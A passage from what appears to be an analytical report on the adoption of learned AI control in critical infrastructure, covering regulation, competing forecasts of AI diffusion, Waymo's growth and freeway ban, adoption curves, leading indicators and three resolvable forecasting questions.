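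Much of the equipment where learned control seems most likely is under lighter rules. In its January 2026 roadmap, NERC (2026) finds that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the stricter tiers of its cybersecurity standards. This growing share includes smaller sites, equipment that third parties operate, and newly registered solar, wind and battery plants. Lee, of the security company Dragos, had reported early uses of decision-making agents in those kinds of plant. The roadmap mainly recommends stronger logins, basic security and encrypting data on public networks. AI appears in it mainly as one of several growing uses of cloud services.

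Texas RE (2026), which enforces grid reliability standards in most of Texas, told utilities in a March presentation that AI "supports human decisions". This describes an advisory role but doesn't require one. Utility Dive reports that in September, New York regulators audited utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency" on it. The warning is not evidence that models operate equipment in New York, because utilities can also become dependent on AI that only gives advice if operators stop making their own forecasts.

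### Do rules slow adoption or make it possible?

The argument that rules slow the adoption of learned control is strongest for nuclear power. In a paper quoted by MeriTalk, American, British and Canadian regulators wrote that the pace of AI is "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of their industry. A model that improves through frequent retraining is much less attractive if each new version needs a new safety case. CISA and its partners also list the lack of AI standards for operational technology and the difficulty of auditing a model's decisions as obstacles for owners.

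Those same obstacles support the opposite view, because an owner who does not know what evidence a regulator will accept may wait until there is a clear standard. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Standards may also arrive too late to help. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, said that the operating environment was changing faster than the standards.

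The history of coal-fired boilers suggests that pollution rules can matter more than software rules. Limits on nitrogen oxides first created demand for neural-network optimisers and later weakened it, and neither change depended on whether the software had permission to act.

The European delay offers a rough test. If owners want to avoid the duties, installations should cluster before December 2027 and then fall. If owners are waiting for clear standards, installations should rise once the standards exist. The test would work best if the standards were published and the duties took effect on different dates, because otherwise the two effects could cancel out. It would also need installation dates from the owners, since the national registers may stay closed.

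How much a rule reveals about use depends on whether the owner needs anyone's approval, and on what record that approval leaves.

| Rule | Approval before a learned model writes setpoints | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | None | None |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Usually the provider's own assessment | National registers, with no public right of access |
| IEC 61508 | None for a controller outside the safety function | At most a certificate for the interlock |
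| NRC licence | Depends on the reactor and the change | Many licensing documents, apart from protected details |
| NERC standards | None for the choice of technology | Little, because security details are confidential |

A licence sets an upper limit on use only where the law requires a licence. If a regulator had licensed closed-loop learned control at 5 of 50 equal power stations, and no station could use it without a licence, the authority share could be at most 10 per cent. It would be zero if all five left the software switched off. A waterworks or a refinery may not need such a licence, in which case not having one doesn't limit use.

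## Forecasts and leading indicators

Laws and licences limit what owners may let a learned system do. A forecast of how fast such systems will spread therefore depends on how quickly owners will act within those limits and how quickly the limits will change. The main published debate about this concerns AI in general. One side expects adoption in dangerous settings to take decades, while the other expects rapid gains in AI's abilities and pressure from the most eager adopters to speed it up.

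### Two views of how fast AI spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI adoption will be slow. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting organisations to use those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but organisations may have to change their staff, habits and even buildings before they benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers cannot foresee every condition a complex model will face and regulators often enforce strict requirements.

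A tool that predicts sepsis in hospital patients did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. A plant model could fail in the same way if its training data included adjustments that operators made after spotting a problem.

Electrification took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. More recently, generative AI has shown a gap between adoption and use, similar to the gap between the number of systems installed and their time in service. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

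None of these examples comes from a control room, but the history of coal-fired boilers fits them fairly well. Many plants stopped using neural-network optimisers that worked, and neither safety rules nor accidents were among the main reasons. If boilers are typical, the organisational part of the argument is stronger than the part about safety rules.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress than they do. The group thinks AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will overcome many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical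 decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

These figures are good evidence that the use of AI for advice can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI will gain direct control of equipment. A doctor can open a chatbot without asking the hospital, but a control-room operator needs help from the plant's engineers to connect one to a valve. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, but does not think they are insurmountable.

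Aggressive adopters also affect the date of the first handover more than the share of plants under learned control. If 5 of 100 equal plants hand over control within a year and the other 95 wait 20 years, the share after one year is at most 5 per cent. If the software cuts costs, competition could lead the others to adopt it sooner, as it might among refineries that sell the same fuel, but a town's waterworks usually has no competitors.

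The two sides also disagree about why driverless cars took so long to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor say the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast companies could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay probably came from how inefficiently AI learns from data, and that efficiency could improve.

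The Yokkaichi column is some evidence that faster learning would not remove the delay. Yokogawa's algorithm can learn from very few trials, but the controller did not move the column's valves itself until about 17 months after the project started.

Even if adoption is slow, people may stop approving each action. Narayanan and Kapoor think that when a system requires such approval, people usually end up giving it without real scrutiny, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and fail-safes, and note that people already build narrow automatic tools for the fastest parts of reactor control while keeping overall control themselves. A slow increase in closed-loop systems would therefore fit their view.

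In November 2025, members of both camps published their points of agreement in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and his co-authors thought AI might remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029, and advised against letting it control critical systems autonomously. This recommendation does not show that either camp expects owners to hold back. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the slow view, also accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether adoption would stay slow if AI became far more capable.

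### What would count against each view

A sharp rise in the authority share of a high-consequence sector would be strong evidence against the slow view, which holds that adoption in such sectors takes decades. An example would be learned systems going from controlling 2 per cent of drinking-water treatment to 40 per cent in five years. An earlier but weaker sign would be owners letting new kinds of model control equipment within months of their release, after little or no time using them only for advice.

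The fast view would look doubtful if AI kept improving and suppliers sold ready-made connections to plant equipment, but the share of critical systems directly controlled by learned systems still barely rose. Competitive industries would be the fairest test. The AI Futures Project forecasts self-improving AI between about 2027 and 2035, so a flat share today is only weak evidence against the fast view.

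Language models improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, yet there is still no public account of a utility or transport operator giving one standing permission to control its equipment. This fits the slow view a little better, but the public record would look the same if operators had given models such permission without disclosing it.

### A prediction of failure by 2028

Gartner's press release *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (12 February 2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. Its example is a predictive model on a power network that mistakes demand for instability and needlessly cuts off whole regions. The model could do this only if it had authority to operate equipment or if its output triggered an automatic rule. Gartner says power networks already rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but most of the documented grid systems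 only forecast or advise.

The prediction has a deadline but is hard to score. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Gartner does not say how large or long a shutdown must be, or who would decide that a misconfigured model caused it. It also counts robots and drones as cyber-physical systems. Gartner has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells advice to the security officers it urges to install override switches.

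Without a probability, the firm also cannot receive a proper score. A common measure is:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the shutdown a 90 per cent chance would score 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it did not.

Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of how far learned control has spread. If each closed-loop system had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing such a shutdown, the chance of at least one shutdown over three years would be about 14 per cent with 50 systems and 95 per cent with 1,000. A shutdown could therefore result from the use of many fairly reliable systems or a few bad ones.

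Narayanan and Kapoor describe a problem with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" through exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of parity by 2040. The rule is clear, but a model could pass every exam without being given authority to control physical equipment. Open public questions about that authority are hard to find.

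### Handover times

To forecast a project, a forecaster can start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, note how often the outcome occurred and how long it took, and then adjust for known differences. For learned control, the natural outcome to track is a system's switch from advising operators to controlling equipment directly, in closed-loop mode.

| Case | Advice or trial without control | Closed-loop mode | Time between them |
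|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | By July 2016 | Results from September 2017 | 14 months or more |
| Yokkaichi column | Six months of checked advice | January 2022 | About 6 months |
| Gaston Unit 4 boiler | Began as an advisory project | Later in the same project | Not given |
| Parish Unit 8 boiler | Owner first asked for advice only | Acceptance test in June 1999 | No advisory period reported |
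| Interstate 24 speed limits | Live data, no control of the signs | March 2024 | Not given |
| Fadhili gas plant | None reported | By October 2025 | No advisory period reported |
| Reclamation river forecasts | A year of daily comparisons before 2024 | None reported | Still advisory in September 2025 |
| Ultramax on boilers | About 65 installations by 2005 | Never | Plants abandoned it |

Only two of these cases have usable times, about six months and at least 14 months. They suggest that a site with a working advisory system can hand over control within a year or two if its managers want to. That is faster than a general expectation of decades, but it applies to individual sites that succeeded. A sector could still take decades if few sites tried.

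Averaging only the completed handovers would make the process look too quick, because it leaves out systems that are still advisory. Suppose ten plants start by using a learned system only for advice. One gives it control after 6 months and another after 14, while the other eight still use it only for advice two years after the start. The completed handovers took 10 months on average, but only 20 per cent of the plants handed over control within two years. A fair estimate has to include the systems that are still advisory and how long each has been so.

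The estimated rate of handover also depends on which systems are counted. River forecasts may not belong in the same class as chemical controllers, because Reclamation never announced a plan to connect the forecasts to a dam's gates. Excluding them makes handover look more common, while including every forecasting tool in public infrastructure would make it look very rare. A forecaster should probably count only systems whose owners have at least considered direct control, then try a wider class to see how much the answer changes.

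### Driverless cars

Public data on driverless taxis is much better than on industrial plants. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and publishes ridership milestones. Its cars rely heavily on learned models. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) gives the ridership figure for May 2024, and *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) gives the figure for August. The next two figures are from *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs).

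| Date | Paid rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | About 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | About 6 months |
| Early 2026 | 500,000 | Just under a year |

A forecaster who assumed that Waymo's weekly rides would keep doubling as quickly as they did in summer 2024 would have expected about 51 million rides a week by November 2026. Waymo was then reporting more than half a million. Growth was still very fast, but its doubling time did not stay constant for long.

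Waymo's plans point to another burst of growth. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants to go from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean a doubling time of about six months. But a fleet plan measures intended capacity, and recent figures from California show how far that can differ from use. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars drove 18 per cent more miles there in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Nearly half of those miles had no passenger. The quarter therefore shows growth if measured by how much driving software does, but a small decline if measured by how much people use it.

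Learned systems can also lose authority, as Waymo's freeway service shows. The company began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 and restored them gradually from late July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

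The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A cumulative count of places where Waymo had offered freeway rides would have stayed at five even though none still had the service. Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets, and the company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

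California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, although the company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The regulator's reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A chemical plant might likewise withdraw a controller that performed well overall but repeatedly mishandled start-ups.

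Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles driven by older versions may not describe the current one. The same applies to an industrial controller that its owner retrains. Years of safe operation by one version are weaker evidence about the next, particularly if the changes affect how the controller behaves in rare situations.

Driverless cars are an imperfect guide to industrial plants. One company operates thousands of similar vehicles and can change the authority of all of them with one decision, whereas each refinery's operator decides separately for its own equipment. A forecast based on Waymo alone would also make rapid growth look much more typical than it is, because it leaves out companies that failed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo with Cruise, which lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber,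 which had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety contributed to both failures.

### Growth curves and ceilings

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The logistic curve is the simplest version:

share after t years = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k sets how fast the share grows, and m is the year it reaches half its ceiling. The ratio of the share achieved to the share remaining before the ceiling grows by a constant factor each year.

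As an illustration, suppose learned systems' authority share of a sector rises from 2 to 10 per cent in five years. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the ratio goes from 2 ÷ 98 to 10 ÷ 90, which is a factor of about 5.4. It must grow by another factor of 9 to reach 50 ÷ 50:

5 years × ln 9 ÷ ln 5.44 = 6.5 years

If the ceiling is 30 per cent, the ratio of the share to the gap remaining below the ceiling rises from 2 ÷ 28 to 10 ÷ 20, a factor of 7. The share goes from 10 per cent to 15 per cent, half its ceiling, in less than two years, and never reaches 50 per cent.

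| Years from the start | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2.5 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 37.7% | 23.3% |
| 11.5 | 50.0% | 25.9% |

The two curves stay within about 0.3 percentage points of each other for the first five years. A random survey of 500 plants could not distinguish them, because its margin of error would be about 2 points either way when the share was 5 per cent. The gap would still be smaller than the margin of error in year 7. The survey would probably begin to separate the curves in about year 8, by which time the forecast would matter less.

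Early growth in adoption looks almost exponential whatever the ceiling is, so even a more elaborate curve cannot reliably estimate the ceiling from early data. An analyst could instead ask how many plants have suitable sensors and remotely operated valves, how many already have good conventional control, and where the law requires a person to act. If 70 per cent of a sector's capacity could not use a learned controller without rebuilding, a ceiling of about 30 per cent would be a sensible starting assumption.

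A new safety standard could also raise the ceiling for learned controllers, and a change in pollution rules could lower it, as happened with neural networks on boilers. An ordinary logistic curve never falls, so it cannot represent withdrawals such as the one on freeways, where authority fell to zero within days. A forecast should therefore treat new handovers and withdrawals separately and give results for several ceilings.

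### Ranking the leading indicators

A leading indicator is something observable that tends to change before learned systems gain direct control of physical systems. The best indicators give long notice, are available to outsiders and are hard to manipulate. The ranking below is a judgement based on all three qualities, because no published study appears to measure how far ahead each indicator moves.

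| Rank | Indicator | Likely notice | Availability | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write access in tenders | Months to years | Good for public buyers, poor for private ones | Low: bidders need an accurate specification |
| 2 | Default modes in suppliers' products | Months to years before wide use | Fair: manuals and release notes | Moderate: brochures are easier to dress up than manuals |
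| 3 | Safety standards | Often years | Good: bodies consult on drafts | Moderate: suppliers help to write them |
| 4 | Insurance terms | Perhaps a year | Poor: mostly private contracts | Low: insurers pay for their own mistakes |
| 5 | Override rates | Weeks to months | Poor: operators hold the logs | High: owners can redefine an override |
| 6 | Control-room staffing | Often none | Fair: job adverts and licence documents | Moderate: employers can reassign or rename posts |
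| 7 | Incidents | None for growth, some for withdrawals | Fair for serious cases, poor for near misses | High: owners may not report them |

Tenders rank first because a buyer who wants software to write to its controls usually has to say so before anyone installs it. The coding method for tenders can separate these requests from requests for one-click approval. The main gap in tender coverage is private plants, so suppliers' products are also worth watching. A major supplier changing its default from "recommend" to "apply within limits" would suggest that it expected many customers to accept closed-loop control. Some customers would still change the setting, as many Claude Code users do.

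Standards give earlier notice than most other indicators but are less closely tied to actual use. A committee may spend years on a standard that few plants adopt, and a plant that keeps its learned controller outside the safety function may never need it. Insurance terms could be more revealing, because an insurer that stopped charging extra for unattended closed-loop operation would be risking its own money on the judgement that such operation adds little risk. Insurance ranks only fourth because outsiders rarely see these terms.

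Override rates can show whether an owner is likely to widen or withdraw authority it has already granted. A falling rate is ambiguous, because operators who have narrowed a controller's limits have little left to override. California publishes a rough equivalent for Waymo, the number of times the company's remote staff helped a stopped car. Hubbard puts it at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so the cars did not become less dependent on help as they drove more.

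Staffing usually changes after a handover, because owners keep their operators until they trust the new arrangement. It also changes for other reasons. If a company used ordinary automation to run twenty waterworks from one control room, the resulting fall in staff would look just like the effect of learned control.

Incidents rank last as a sign of growth but would rank near the top as a warning of withdrawal. In June 2026, five months before California's ban, Waymo filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter. The type of incident was much more informative than the overall collision rate, which would have been misleading. That rate fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest in seven quarters of comparable data, and the ban came six weeks after the quarter ended.

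The only way to know how useful these indicators are is to check them against later handovers. If half the plants that requested write access in their tenders were in closed-loop mode three years later, compared with 5 per cent of similar plants that did not, such requests would be a strong indicator. If the figures were 12 and 10 per cent, the requests would have little predictive value.

### Three questions for forecasters

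The following questions cover demand for closed-loop control, a serious failure, and the return of authority after it has been withdrawn. Each has a rule specifying who or what decides the answer, so that two people with opposite expectations should agree on the result.

**1. Will at least 5 per cent of a random sample of European tenders from 2027 ask for closed-loop control by a learned system?** The population is all contract notices published on Tenders Electronic Daily from 1 January to 31 December 2027 with the main purchase code 42961200, for supervisory control systems. On 1 February 2028, the organiser draws 200 at random, or takes all of them if there are fewer. Two people independently read each notice and its specification, and a third settles disagreements. A notice counts only if the software learns from data and the buyer wants it to change setpoints or actuators without prior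 approval. Notices that are unclear or lack a specification do not count. The answer is yes if at least 5 per cent of the sample counts, and the question is void if the population contains fewer than 50 notices.

**2. Will a learned system cut off an essential service to at least 100,000 people in a G20 country by the end of 2028?** This is a stricter version of Gartner's prediction. At least 100,000 people in one of the group's 19 member countries must lose mains electricity, gas or water for an hour or more, in an event that begins between 12 February 2026 and 31 December 2028. The answer is yes only if a government body, regulator or network operator publishes a report by 31 December 2029 that attributes the event at least partly to a command a learned system issued without prior human approval. A forecast that people or conventional software acted on does not count as such a command,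 and deliberate attacks are excluded.

**3. Will California let Waymo carry passengers on a freeway without a driver before 1 July 2027?** The answer is yes if the state's Department of Motor Vehicles removes or relaxes the restriction of 11 November 2026 enough to allow passenger trips on at least one California freeway with nobody in the driver's seat. The change must take effect by 30 June 2027, Pacific time, and the department must confirm it in a permit document or public statement by 31 July. Permission to test without passengers does not count, nor does a return to freeways in other states. If a court suspends the restriction but the department does not change it, the answer is no.
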